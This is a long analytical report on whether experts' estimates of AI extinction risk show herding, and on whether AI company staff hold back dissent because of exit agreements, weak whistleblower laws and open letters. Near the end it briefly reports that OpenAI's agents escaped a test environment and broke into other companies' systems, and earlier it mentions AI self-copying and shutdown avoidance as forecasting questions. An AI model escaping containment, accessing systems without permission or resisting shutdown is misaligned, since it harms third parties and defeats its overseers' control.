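Some of the spread also comes from how people respond to the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked participants to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. On average, participants assigned 9% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", well below the mean of 16.2% for the direct question. Differences in wording may explain part of this gap, but answers this sensitive to wording will also vary for reasons unrelated to evidence. This noise can hide herding, as it can in inflation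 forecasts.

Kauk asked 241 AI language models the direct question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models agreed with one another much more closely than the researchers did. The standard deviation of their answers was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'. The models did not see one another's answers, but they had probably learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. They referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

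### No sampling error for opinions

The wide spread of the researchers' answers doesn't rule out herding, because the answers might have been even further apart if each researcher had answered independently. Sampling error shows how much independent polls should differ, but opinions have no equivalent. The spread of independent answers would depend on how much evidence each researcher has that the others lack, and on how differently they weigh the evidence they share.

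If the experts had all read the same papers and weighed them the same way, their honest answers would be identical. If each relied mainly on her own experience, honest answers might have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the observed 23 would be a sign of excess agreement. (The maximum is 50, when half the group answers 0% and the other half 100%.) Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

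When experts forecast a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI in 2030, their own uncertainty provides a partial benchmark. Suppose each expert thinks she could easily be six points off. If she is right about that, and her colleagues have equally good but entirely separate evidence, their forecasts should also scatter by about six points. A much smaller scatter would mean that they share evidence or a method, or that they are copying. If *V* is the variance of each expert's error and *B* is the variance between experts' forecasts, the correlation between their errors is

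*ρ* = 1 − *B* / *V*.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel to uncertainty within each expert, and roughly half to disagreement between experts. On this reasoning, *B* is about equal to *V* and *ρ* is about zero, so the experts disagreed as much as people with separate evidence would.

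That conclusion depends on the experts knowing how uncertain they should be. If their errors are typically twice as large as they expect, the true *V* is four times *B*, and *ρ* is 0.75. The comparison also doesn't work for extinction, where researchers have to use less direct substitutes, because an expert's answer of 5% already includes all her uncertainty about the event.

### Differences between communities

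One substitute is to compare the spread of estimates within a community with the differences between communities. If experts throughout the field were converging on one accepted number, different communities should give similar estimates.

Experts disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and others were superforecasters. Grace and colleagues quote median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk.

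In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a related question about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, including those that AI directly causes. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes this round, and the medians appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

| Group | Year asked | Outcome | Median |
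|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, panel | 2026 | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 5% |
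| Superforecasters, panel | 2026 | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2.4% |

The estimates are for different outcomes, so only groups that answered the same question are directly comparable. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' in the tournament and about twice the superforecasters' on the panel.

The tournament included a question about catastrophes of the same size as those in the panel's question. The superforecasters' median probability of one by 2100 was about 2.1%, close to the 2.4% in 2026. The experts' median was 12%, compared with 5% in 2026. The gap between the two groups narrowed, possibly because the institute recruited different experts rather than because anyone changed their mind.

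The spread of estimates within each community is harder to find, because reports usually give only medians. But Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75% for the median of the 88 superforecasters. For a group of that size, this interval covers roughly the 40th to the 60th percentile of the answers, so even the middle fifth of the superforecasters differed by a factor of about seven. They agreed that the risk was low, but did not settle on a single number, as they might have if they had copied one another.

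### What debate changed

Another substitute is to see whether people's estimates converge when they talk. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. Superforecasters and experts exchanged millions of words, yet their estimates remained far apart. This is good evidence that the two groups did not herd towards each other, since they knew each other's numbers and had months to adjust their own.

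A forum user pointed out that the background material given to participants listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, and suspected that the experts had been reluctant to stray from that figure. The experts may have copied it, but a list of earlier estimates is also common evidence that people can reasonably give some weight. The superforecasters had the same list and ended up far below 5%.

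In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them work on finding out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group initially put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The best ones concerned developments such as AI systems that can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to even a top question to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups' estimates.

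Neither group changed its estimates much, and the researchers found little sign that people had misunderstood each other's arguments. The groups differed in their long-term expectations and in their general views of how the world changes. They were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity and the concerned group giving 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about how soon such effects could occur.

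The 22 people's failure to converge does not show that each formed a view independently. A sceptic who trusts other sceptics can listen to the concerned group for weeks and still defer to her own side. The institute also chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between their views is no evidence of how divided the field is.

Convergence would also have been ambiguous, since people who exchange arguments come to share evidence. In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel in several rounds and show the members a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds and 272 AI experts. If the spread of answers in such a study narrows, members may have learned from each other's reasons or simply moved their answers towards the group's. Those who disagreed most may also have dropped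 out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, so track records also do not settle which group to trust.

### Predicting other people's answers

A cleverer approach is to ask each person both what she thinks and what she expects other people to answer. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy showed how this can help in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group as a whole predicted,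 which is a sign that those who chose it know something the rest do not.

Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed a related method for numerical estimates in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). The method uses people's predictions of others' answers to correct the average for evidence they share, such as the single report in the earlier example of five forecasts.

Suppose all the experts in a survey have read a report that puts the risk from AI at 10%. Each also has private evidence and gives it the same weight as the report. One expert's private evidence points to 2%, so she answers 6%. Another's points to 6%, so he answers 8%.

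Each then guesses the average answer of the others. The first expert knows that they have all read the report. She doesn't know their private evidence, but her best guess is that it points to the true risk, which she thinks is 6%. She therefore expects their average to be 8%, halfway between 10% and 6%. By the same reasoning, the second expert expects 9%.

| | Private evidence | Own answer | Guess about others |
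|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Second expert | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Average | 4% | 7% | 8.5% |

An observer sees only the last two columns. The experts' answers differ by two points and their guesses by one, and the ratio, one half, is the weight *w* that they give to private evidence. If *x̄* is the average answer and *ḡ* the average guess, then

average private evidence = *x̄* + (*x̄* − *ḡ*) / *w* = 7 − 1.5 / 0.5 = 4%

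shared evidence = *x̄* − (*x̄* − *ḡ*) / (1 − *w*) = 7 + 1.5 / 0.5 = 10%.

The observer has recovered both without reading the report or knowing the true risk. If a hundred experts showed the same pattern, their hundred pieces of private evidence should far outweigh one report, and the best estimate would be close to 4%, not 7%. When the weight is unknown, Palley and Soll's cautious version moves the average away from the guesses by the size of the gap, to 5.5%.

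This method separates shared from private evidence, but it does not show how the shared evidence spread. The 10% could come from a careful report or from a rumour that everyone copied. Herding in the answers also distorts the result. Suppose both experts move their answers halfway towards what they expect others to say, to 7% and 8.5%, without changing those expectations. The formula then gives 6.6% for the average private evidence instead of 4%. Anonymous answers, as in the staff survey described earlier, would reduce this problem.

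The assumptions are also hard to meet on a question like extinction. Not all experts know what the others have read, and those who know mostly like-minded people may guess badly about everyone else.

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected people's predictions of how others would answer. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, tournament participants who predicted others' answers more accurately tended to give lower estimates of risk. That may reflect superior judgment, or it may be only that superforecasters are practised at prediction and also happened to give low estimates. Such predictions are also easy to misreport. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a post about its expert panel, needed correcting after readers noticed that it had misdescribed a question of this type.

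### Who joins each camp

Self-selection could explain much of the agreement inside each community. People who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to work on AI safety, and people who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. Safety researchers would then give high estimates even if they had all made up their minds before they met.

Audiences are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Its authors attribute the difference partly to who chose to attend, but they also worded the question differently and asked it more than two years later.

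Anonymous surveys support the same conclusion. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which polled people working on long-term risks from AI, a commenter noted that three earlier anonymous surveys of other groups had produced notably lower estimates. The choice of respondents, not anonymity, can explain that difference.

Critics of the AI safety community say that selection affects its arguments as well as its membership. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere gave this as a reason to distrust very high estimates of AI risk. He worried about which arguments people discover and pass on, and about the community's ability to judge them.

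Suppose there are ten arguments for concern, each of which multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1.5, and ten against, each of which divides them by 1.5. A community that looks harder for reasons to worry finds eight of the arguments for concern but only four of those against. A newcomer who starts at 5% and honestly weighs all twelve will multiply her odds by 1.5⁴, or about five, and end up at 21%. So will every other newcomer who starts at 5%. They agree because they share the same lopsided evidence, and none of them has herded. Each could correct for this if she knew how hard people had looked on each side, but nobody keeps a record of that.

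Safety researchers can reply that sceptical groups are selected too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about the field's potential. Someone who thought AI research might end humanity would be less likely to take it up. Superforecasters earn their title on questions that resolve within a few years, where expecting little change is usually right, and that habit could mislead them about an unprecedented technology. Arguments for concern can also go unheard because, as a forum writer points out, some of the strongest would describe how to build a dangerous AI, so careful people keep them to themselves.

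Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey, and about 10% replied. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 34%, not the 51% found among respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find researchers.

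Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous survey for how it framed the question and for its links to effective altruism. AI Impacts has defended its method. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare had replied at similar rates in 2023, but they could not compare response rates by opinion about extinction because they did not know what non-respondents thought.

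Smaller samples are even more exposed to sorting. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One put the chance of extinction at about a half and another at at least 10%. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers called the sample unrepresentative because they had found people through their own contacts and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

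Researchers could separate sorting from influence by recording people's estimates before they choose a field and again several years later. If future safety researchers already gave high estimates as students, sorting would explain the difference. If their estimates rose after they joined, they had either learned something or begun to conform. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability AI researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome. That counts slightly against a steady drift towards the field's prevailing view, but senior researchers entered the field at a different time, and those who became alarmed may have left.

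### Herding inside a camp

Experts across the field can disagree widely even if those inside each camp copy each other a lot. Suppose two camps are of equal size. If everyone judged alone, the average estimate would be 20% in one camp and 30% in the other, with a standard deviation of 15 points inside each. The standard deviation across the field would then be 15.8 points.

Now suppose each camp has an admired leader, one whose estimate is 5% and one whose estimate is 45%, and every member moves 70% of the way towards their own leader's estimate. The camp averages become 9.5% and 40.5%, and the standard deviation inside each camp falls from 15 points to 4.5. The standard deviation across the whole field, however, rises slightly, to 16.1 points. An observer who looked only at the whole field would find no excess agreement, although everyone in it was herding.

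Members of a camp are more likely to follow their own leaders if they don't take the other side seriously. In the 2023 survey, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were to a large extent, or almost entirely, due to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone who believes this has little reason to adjust her estimate in response to a worried outsider's, but she may still adjust it in response to a colleague's.

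To detect this kind of herding, an observer has to measure the spread of estimates within each camp, and preferably follow the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is one possible source of data, because it questions the same experts and superforecasters repeatedly over three years. If the institute asked about extinction more than once and recorded which colleagues each member relies on, it could check whether members' estimates move towards those of the colleagues they name.

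## AI company staff and safety researchers: whether dissent is held back

People who build AI systems see evidence that outsiders do not, so it matters whether they can say what they conclude from it. An employee who thinks AI is dangerous may keep quiet to protect her job or her shares. One who thinks the danger is exaggerated may also keep quiet if her colleagues and managers take the danger for granted. These two kinds of silence would distort what the public hears in opposite directions.

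### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2024), even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

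Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, left OpenAI that year and refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said, in a statement reprinted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that he had not known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But such a threat can work without being carried out. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) describes leaked documents that show the company using equity to press people to sign.

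Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to Quartz, it also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most of them. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that anyone the company had not released could not say so.

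An agreement like this makes silence almost uninformative. Suppose half of the people who leave a company have serious concerns, and 40% of those would voice them if there were no agreement. A former employee's silence would then lower the chance that she is worried from 50% to about 38%. If only 5% of the worried ones would speak under the agreement, her silence would lower the chance only to about 49%.

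### The right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that listed human extinction among the possible dangers. TIME reported that 11 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and that six of the 13 withheld their names. The signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal. One signer, Saunders (2024), told a US Senate committee that September that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted AI companies to make responsible decisions about AGI on their own.

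The six anonymous signatures are direct evidence that some insiders had concerns they would not put their names to, but we can't tell from them how many others shared those concerns and would not sign even anonymously.

California has since given some employees legal protection. Under SB 53, a state law that took effect on 1 January 2026, developers of the most powerful models may not stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell the whistleblower each month what they have done in response.

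An expert panel had recommended whistleblower protections for all employees, contractors and third parties. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators bargained with the industry in the final weeks and left the protections hard to qualify for. A federal bill would also cover contractors and former employees, but Congress had not passed it by early November 2026 (The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)).

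Formal protections may not reassure staff who are unsure how their employer will react to dissent. Sayidali and her co-authors, who want stronger laws, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is right may decide not to risk objecting themselves.

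These laws also deal with specific dangers and violations. An engineer who simply believes that the chance of catastrophe is one in five, or that her colleagues are alarmist, has no incident to report.

### What safety researchers think their colleagues believe

People in the AI safety community may feel pressure to sound more worried than they are. The best evidence comes from two spring 2024 surveys by AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists took part.

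In the surveys described in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, participants rated statements on a five-point scale, first for themselves ("I think X") and later for their group ("I think the community believes X"). Several of their guesses about the group were quite inaccurate. Longtermism, in the second row below, is the view that people should give high priority to the long-term future.

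| Group | Question | Own views | Guesses about the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | How promising is work on AI and other existential risks? | Average 3.84 out of 5 | Average 4.43 |
| Effective altruists | Was the movement's shift towards longtermism good? | About 25% agreed | Over 40% would agree |
| Alignment researchers | Will AGI arrive within five years? | Most did not expect it | Most others would expect it |
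| Alignment researchers | Will the field make significant progress before AGI? | Fairly hopeful | Less hopeful |

In all four rows, people overestimated how far others held the view they associated with the AI safety movement, whether that was urgency, pessimism or concern for the distant future. Pluralistic ignorance would produce this pattern, and the pattern could lead people to keep their doubts to themselves.

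However, the surveys do not show that anyone held back dissent. Unlike the staff survey proposed earlier for the IMF, AE Studio's surveys collected no signed answers to compare with the anonymous answers and the guesses about colleagues. People can misjudge a group whose members all speak freely, for instance because they listen mostly to its best-known members. AE Studio suggests that effective altruists may have inferred the movement's priorities from its largest funders, who give a lot to work on existential risk. The effective altruists also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their community values high intelligence, an error with no obvious connection to hidden doubts about AI.

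The wording may have widened some gaps. If 45% of a group answer 5 and the rest answer lower, the average might be 3.8, but a member could reasonably say the community believes 5 because that is the most common answer. AE Studio proposes asking people to predict the full spread of answers next time.

AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader who had abandoned the survey halfway suspected that the alignment sample consisted mostly of junior people, and that some would not answer candidly for a little-known company. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, it also noted that the effective altruists' guesses resembled the findings of a 2020 survey. This could mean that opinion had changed since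 2020 without people noticing, or that the guesses were right about the movement and wrong only about the people who answered the survey.

There is a little evidence of pressure in the other direction, even among people who work on these risks. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one of them recalled feeling uneasy about giving his true probabilities in a 2020 survey, because they might make him or the community seem weird, though he gave them anyway.

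More recent polls have asked about other disputes. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports a survey of researchers and the wider community on controversial questions in alignment. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* set out to compare forum users with a panel of 15 researchers, and its organisers said people they had talked to had very different intuitions about where the community stands. Some of those intuitions must be wrong. If pollsters recorded them alongside each person's own answers, they could check whether the errors of 2024 have persisted.

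### A letter with 1,134 signatures

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list of signers made that day contains 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

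At least 1,134 people at these companies were willing to back a mild request, 867 of them under their own names. The count is a much weaker measure of how worried they were, because the organisers chose words that people with different views could accept. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi praised the letter for this and called one phrase "maximally ambiguous on purpose". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, complained that the signers were soft-pedalling.

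Each signer adds one to the total, but the comments that 70 of them left show that the wording covered a wide range of views. One Anthropic employee did not believe that the current pace was dangerous. Another called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal". A signer at OpenAI described his own endorsement as conflicted.

Politicians have nevertheless treated the total as evidence. Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, mentioned the more than 1,300 signers when he announced his support in Congress.

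Most staff did not sign the letter. According to figures that thezvi quotes, which use headcounts from LinkedIn, 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. The last figure is especially rough because the signers include people from Google Cloud, while the headcount seems to cover only DeepMind. The roughly 96% who did not sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences, found the letter too weak, or never heard of it. If some of them supported it silently, true support could be many times higher than 4%.

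### Did signers follow one another?

Visible signatures can lead others to sign, as in Kuran's example of the ten economists, and some signers hoped they would. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Five months earlier, Google and OpenAI staff had given a similar reason for a letter about military AI, saying that the pressure on their companies worked only if "none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). A public list shows people where others stand, but each later signature is then weaker evidence of what the signer would have done alone.

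About 86% of the 1,324 people who had signed by 2 August (Willison (2026)) were already on the list at launch, so the published list could not have influenced their decision to sign. But some may have known which colleagues had signed, or followed a manager who asked them to. The order of names is no guide to who signed first, because the site put senior people first and most anonymous signers last.

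Many signers also had the same recent evidence. A week before the launch, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A Meta engineer cited the break-in as his warning sign.

The organisers could separate these influences if they had recorded when each person signed. A jump in signatures across many teams on the day of OpenAI's announcement would suggest common evidence. If signatures spread through one team after its leader signed, copying would be more likely, although people on a team also share information and may have joined it because they think alike. Organisers of a future letter could get a firmer answer by showing each employee, at random, either the text alone or the text with the names of colleagues who had signed.

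### When the employer agrees

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the 2026 letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Employees of either company who signed were not defying their employer, unlike those who signed the 2024 letter. A smaller share of signers were anonymous, 24% compared with six of 13 in 2024. This is weak evidence that people had become less afraid, because a random 13 of the 2026 signers would include six or more anonymous ones about one time in 16.

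A comparison between companies is more suggestive. On akrolsmir's copy, more than a third of Google's signers were anonymous, compared with about a fifth of those from Anthropic and OpenAI. People may feel safer signing openly when their leaders agree with them. But some of those who signed before the launch can't have known that the companies would endorse the letter, and staff may have other reasons for privacy, such as fear of online abuse.

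An employer's support for a position can also discourage employees from opposing it. An Anthropic researcher who thinks talk of pacing is premature would now be publicly disagreeing with her chief executive if she said so. Supporters of the letter could sign anonymously, but opponents had no equivalent list to sign. Nobody has documented a company punishing an employee for refusing to sign, but milder pressure, such as awkwardness with colleagues, would not appear in the public record.

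Two of the signers soon went much further than the letter. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, called him "correct" and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026)). So at least one current employee could voice extreme concern in public, though a junior colleague or someone at another company might not feel as free.

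### Counting the silent

The exit agreements, the equity at stake and the anonymous signatures are documented, but nobody has measured how many people these pressures silenced, or whether more of them were hiding alarm or doubts about it. A view's absence from print also doesn't prove that anyone suppressed it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study based on 17 interviews with experts, notes that many opinions in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

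A small random sample of employees would be more informative than a long list of volunteers. An anonymous survey of 400 randomly chosen employees would be accurate to within about five percentage points if nearly all of them replied. The survey should ask whether their company overstates or understates the risk from AI, and whether they have said so to colleagues.

Suppose 30% of staff think the company understates the risk and half of them have said so, while 15% think it overstates the risk and a third of them have said so. Colleagues would hear three people call for more caution for every one who called for less, although the true ratio is two to one. More people would be hiding alarm (15% of staff) than doubt (10%), yet the opinions voiced would still make staff seem more alarmed than they are.
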